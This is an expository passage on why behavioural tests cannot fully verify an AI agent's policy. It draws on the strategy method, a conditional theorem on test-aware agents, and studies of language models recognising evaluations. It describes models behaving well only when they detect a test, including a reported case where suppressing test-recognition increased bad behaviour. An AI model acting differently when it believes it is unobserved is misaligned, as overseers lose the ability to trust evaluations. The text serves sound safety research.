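To choose a test, somebody has to think of the situation and estimate its cost. Building a realistic version may also be expensive, especially if it involves a bank, a hospital or a large computer network. The failure rate in chosen tests also differs from the failure rate in use. If the agent makes a mistake in 20 of 100 tests of a situation that occurs in one run in 1,000, the estimated rate of that mistake in use is 0.02% of runs, not 20%.

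Some test situations will never occur outside testing. Testing the three-room agent in the cellar would reduce the compatible set from two policies to one, but if the agent never goes there on its own, this would not improve predictions about its ordinary runs. Retraining the agent because of what it did in the cellar might even make its behaviour in the other rooms worse. However, it is often hard to know in advance that a situation is impossible, and an attacker may be able to create one that would not otherwise occur.

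### Asking for every choice in advance

Experimental economists can observe people's choices at decision points that a game may never reach. In the strategy method, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1967, each player states in advance what they would do in every situation. The experimenter then carries out whichever choice applies.

In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. If offers are in whole dollars, there are 11 possible offers and 2^11 = 2,048 deterministic policies for the second player. Playing the game once reveals the response to one offer and leaves 1,024 policies. If most people offer $4 or $5, repeated games may never show how the second player responds to an offer of $1. With the strategy method, the second player gives all 11 responses before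 learning the actual offer.

People might choose differently when an unfair offer is real than when it is only one possibility on a list. In a 2011 survey, Jordi Brandts and Gary Charness examined 29 comparisons between the strategy method and ordinary play. They found no difference in sixteen, a difference in four, and mixed results in nine. People tended to punish others less under the strategy method, so an experimenter using it could underestimate how strongly they would react to actual bad treatment. But Brandts and Charness found no case in which changing the experiment had an effect under the strategy method but not in ordinary play. The method therefore seems more reliable for comparing conditions than for measuring how often people will make a given choice.

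The number of questions limits the strategy method to short games. An agent that makes 10 decisions, with two possible observations after each, would have to answer 1,023 questions, and one that makes 20 would have to answer more than a million.

Asking a language model what it would do in a situation is less informative, because the answer doesn't usually commit it to acting that way. The question also becomes part of the model's context, so the model is at a different decision point from the one the question describes. A tester would need to compare the model's answers with its actions in a sample of real cases before relying on its answers in others.

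### Policies that respond to being tested

A chosen test can put the agent in almost any situation except one in which nobody is testing it. If the agent can tell whether it is being tested, that adds a yes-or-no feature to every state and doubles the number of states. The office robot would have 2,048 states instead of 1,024. Even if its owner tested it in every combination of the original ten features, the tests would cover only half of the states, and 2^1024 policies, or about 10^308, would still be compatible with the results. More tests of the same kind would not reduce that number.

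Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, sets out this problem as a theorem. It concerns a tester who wants to infer from an agent's behaviour whether it follows the intended rules in all situations. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The tester sees behaviour in only a finite set of possible histories.
- The agents under consideration include some whose behaviour can depend on signals associated with being tested.
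- At least two of these agents behave identically throughout the test histories and differently in some other history.

No test limited to those histories can therefore distinguish the two agents, since each possible test record is as likely from one as from the other. Repeating the tests doesn't help, because it only adds data from a distribution the two agents share.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, that two possible agents differ only where the tester does not look, just as two policies in the compatible set can differ at an unvisited decision point. Someone who rejected that assumption, for instance because of evidence about how training works, could avoid the conclusion. The second assumption explains why careful testers might keep missing the same decision points. Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as conditional rather than a universal impossibility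 result, and notes that tests can still find failures and measure how an agent behaves under the tested conditions.

Tests can fail to tell safe agents from unsafe ones even when no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of an agent crossing a bridge over lava. The tester uses 1,000 layouts, all with guardrails, but in actual use the guardrails are present only half the time. Three different agents would look the same in these tests. One always crosses safely. Another relies on the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. The third crosses carefully when it sees many guardrails and otherwise takes a dangerous shortcut to save steps.

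In this example, the tester could solve the problem by removing some guardrails. That is harder when nobody knows which features the agent responds to. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to behave differently depending on whether its instructions made the test explicit. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a policy, but not how often it does so by accident.

The less an agent can tell about whether it is in a test, the less its behaviour can depend on it. Santos-Grueiro puts a limit on this. Suppose tests and actual use are equally likely, and let I be the mutual information between what the agent observes and which of the two it is in, measured with natural logarithms. Then the probability of any action can differ between tests and use by at most

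√(2I).

If the only clue is a signal that is right 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and the limit is 10 percentage points, compared with 86 percentage points for a signal that is right 90% of the time. An agent that acted on the 55% signal could take some action in 45% of tests and 55% of actual uses, so the tests would still reveal that action. But testers can't easily calculate I, because it covers everything the agent observes, including differences between tests and actual use that the testers haven't noticed.

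Some evidence suggests that language models can often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models records of conversations and agent runs, some from tests and some from actual use. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a random test record as more likely to be a test than a random real one about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that in about 13% of conversations in one set of automated safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested.

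Both figures describe models that newer ones have overtaken, and they measure different things. Needham and colleagues asked the models directly, which shows that the models could recognise tests but not that they would do so without being asked. Anthropic counted the suspicions that the model expressed, but the model might have recognised other tests without saying so. Neither figure shows how often recognising a test changed what a model did.

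Testers can make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on records of actual use. They can also keep features of the tests in place during use, so that the two differ less. If the bridge always has guardrails, the agent that takes shortcuts when they are missing will always cross safely. Finally, observers can monitor real runs, which reach the decision points that tests cannot. Monitoring has the same limits as ordinary observation, since rare situations seldom come up and a failure may do harm before anyone notices it.

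### What evidence from inside the model could add

Evidence about internal state can make a finite-state machine easier to test. Some machines can report their state on request. Lee and Yannakakis show that if these reports are reliable, the tester only has to follow every transition between states once and check the report each time, rather than infer the state from long sequences of inputs and outputs. If the reports may be faulty, the tester has to check them too.

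A developer with access to a language model's weights can measure its internal activity. If some pattern of activity distinguishes tests from actual use, the developer can check whether it affects the model's actions. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing activity associated with recognising tests. In some cases the model then behaved badly more often, which is evidence that its good behaviour had partly depended on recognising tests. Suppressing the activity may also have impaired the model in other ways, so the result doesn't show exactly how it would behave in actual use.

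The weights and the surrounding software together specify the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, at every decision point. In principle, a developer who has both therefore has a complete description of the policy, and the compatible set contains only that policy. But it is hard to work out what the description implies for situations nobody has tried. Running the model on a chosen input, like any other test, reveals its behaviour at only one more decision point.

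To do better, the developer needs an internal measurement that reveals something about many decision points at once. For example, showing that the model had no information about whether it was in a test would rule out every policy that depends on that information. This is hard to show, because a developer who doesn't find the information may have just looked in the wrong place. Santos-Grueiro considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects dependable good behaviour rather than a rule that works only under test conditions.
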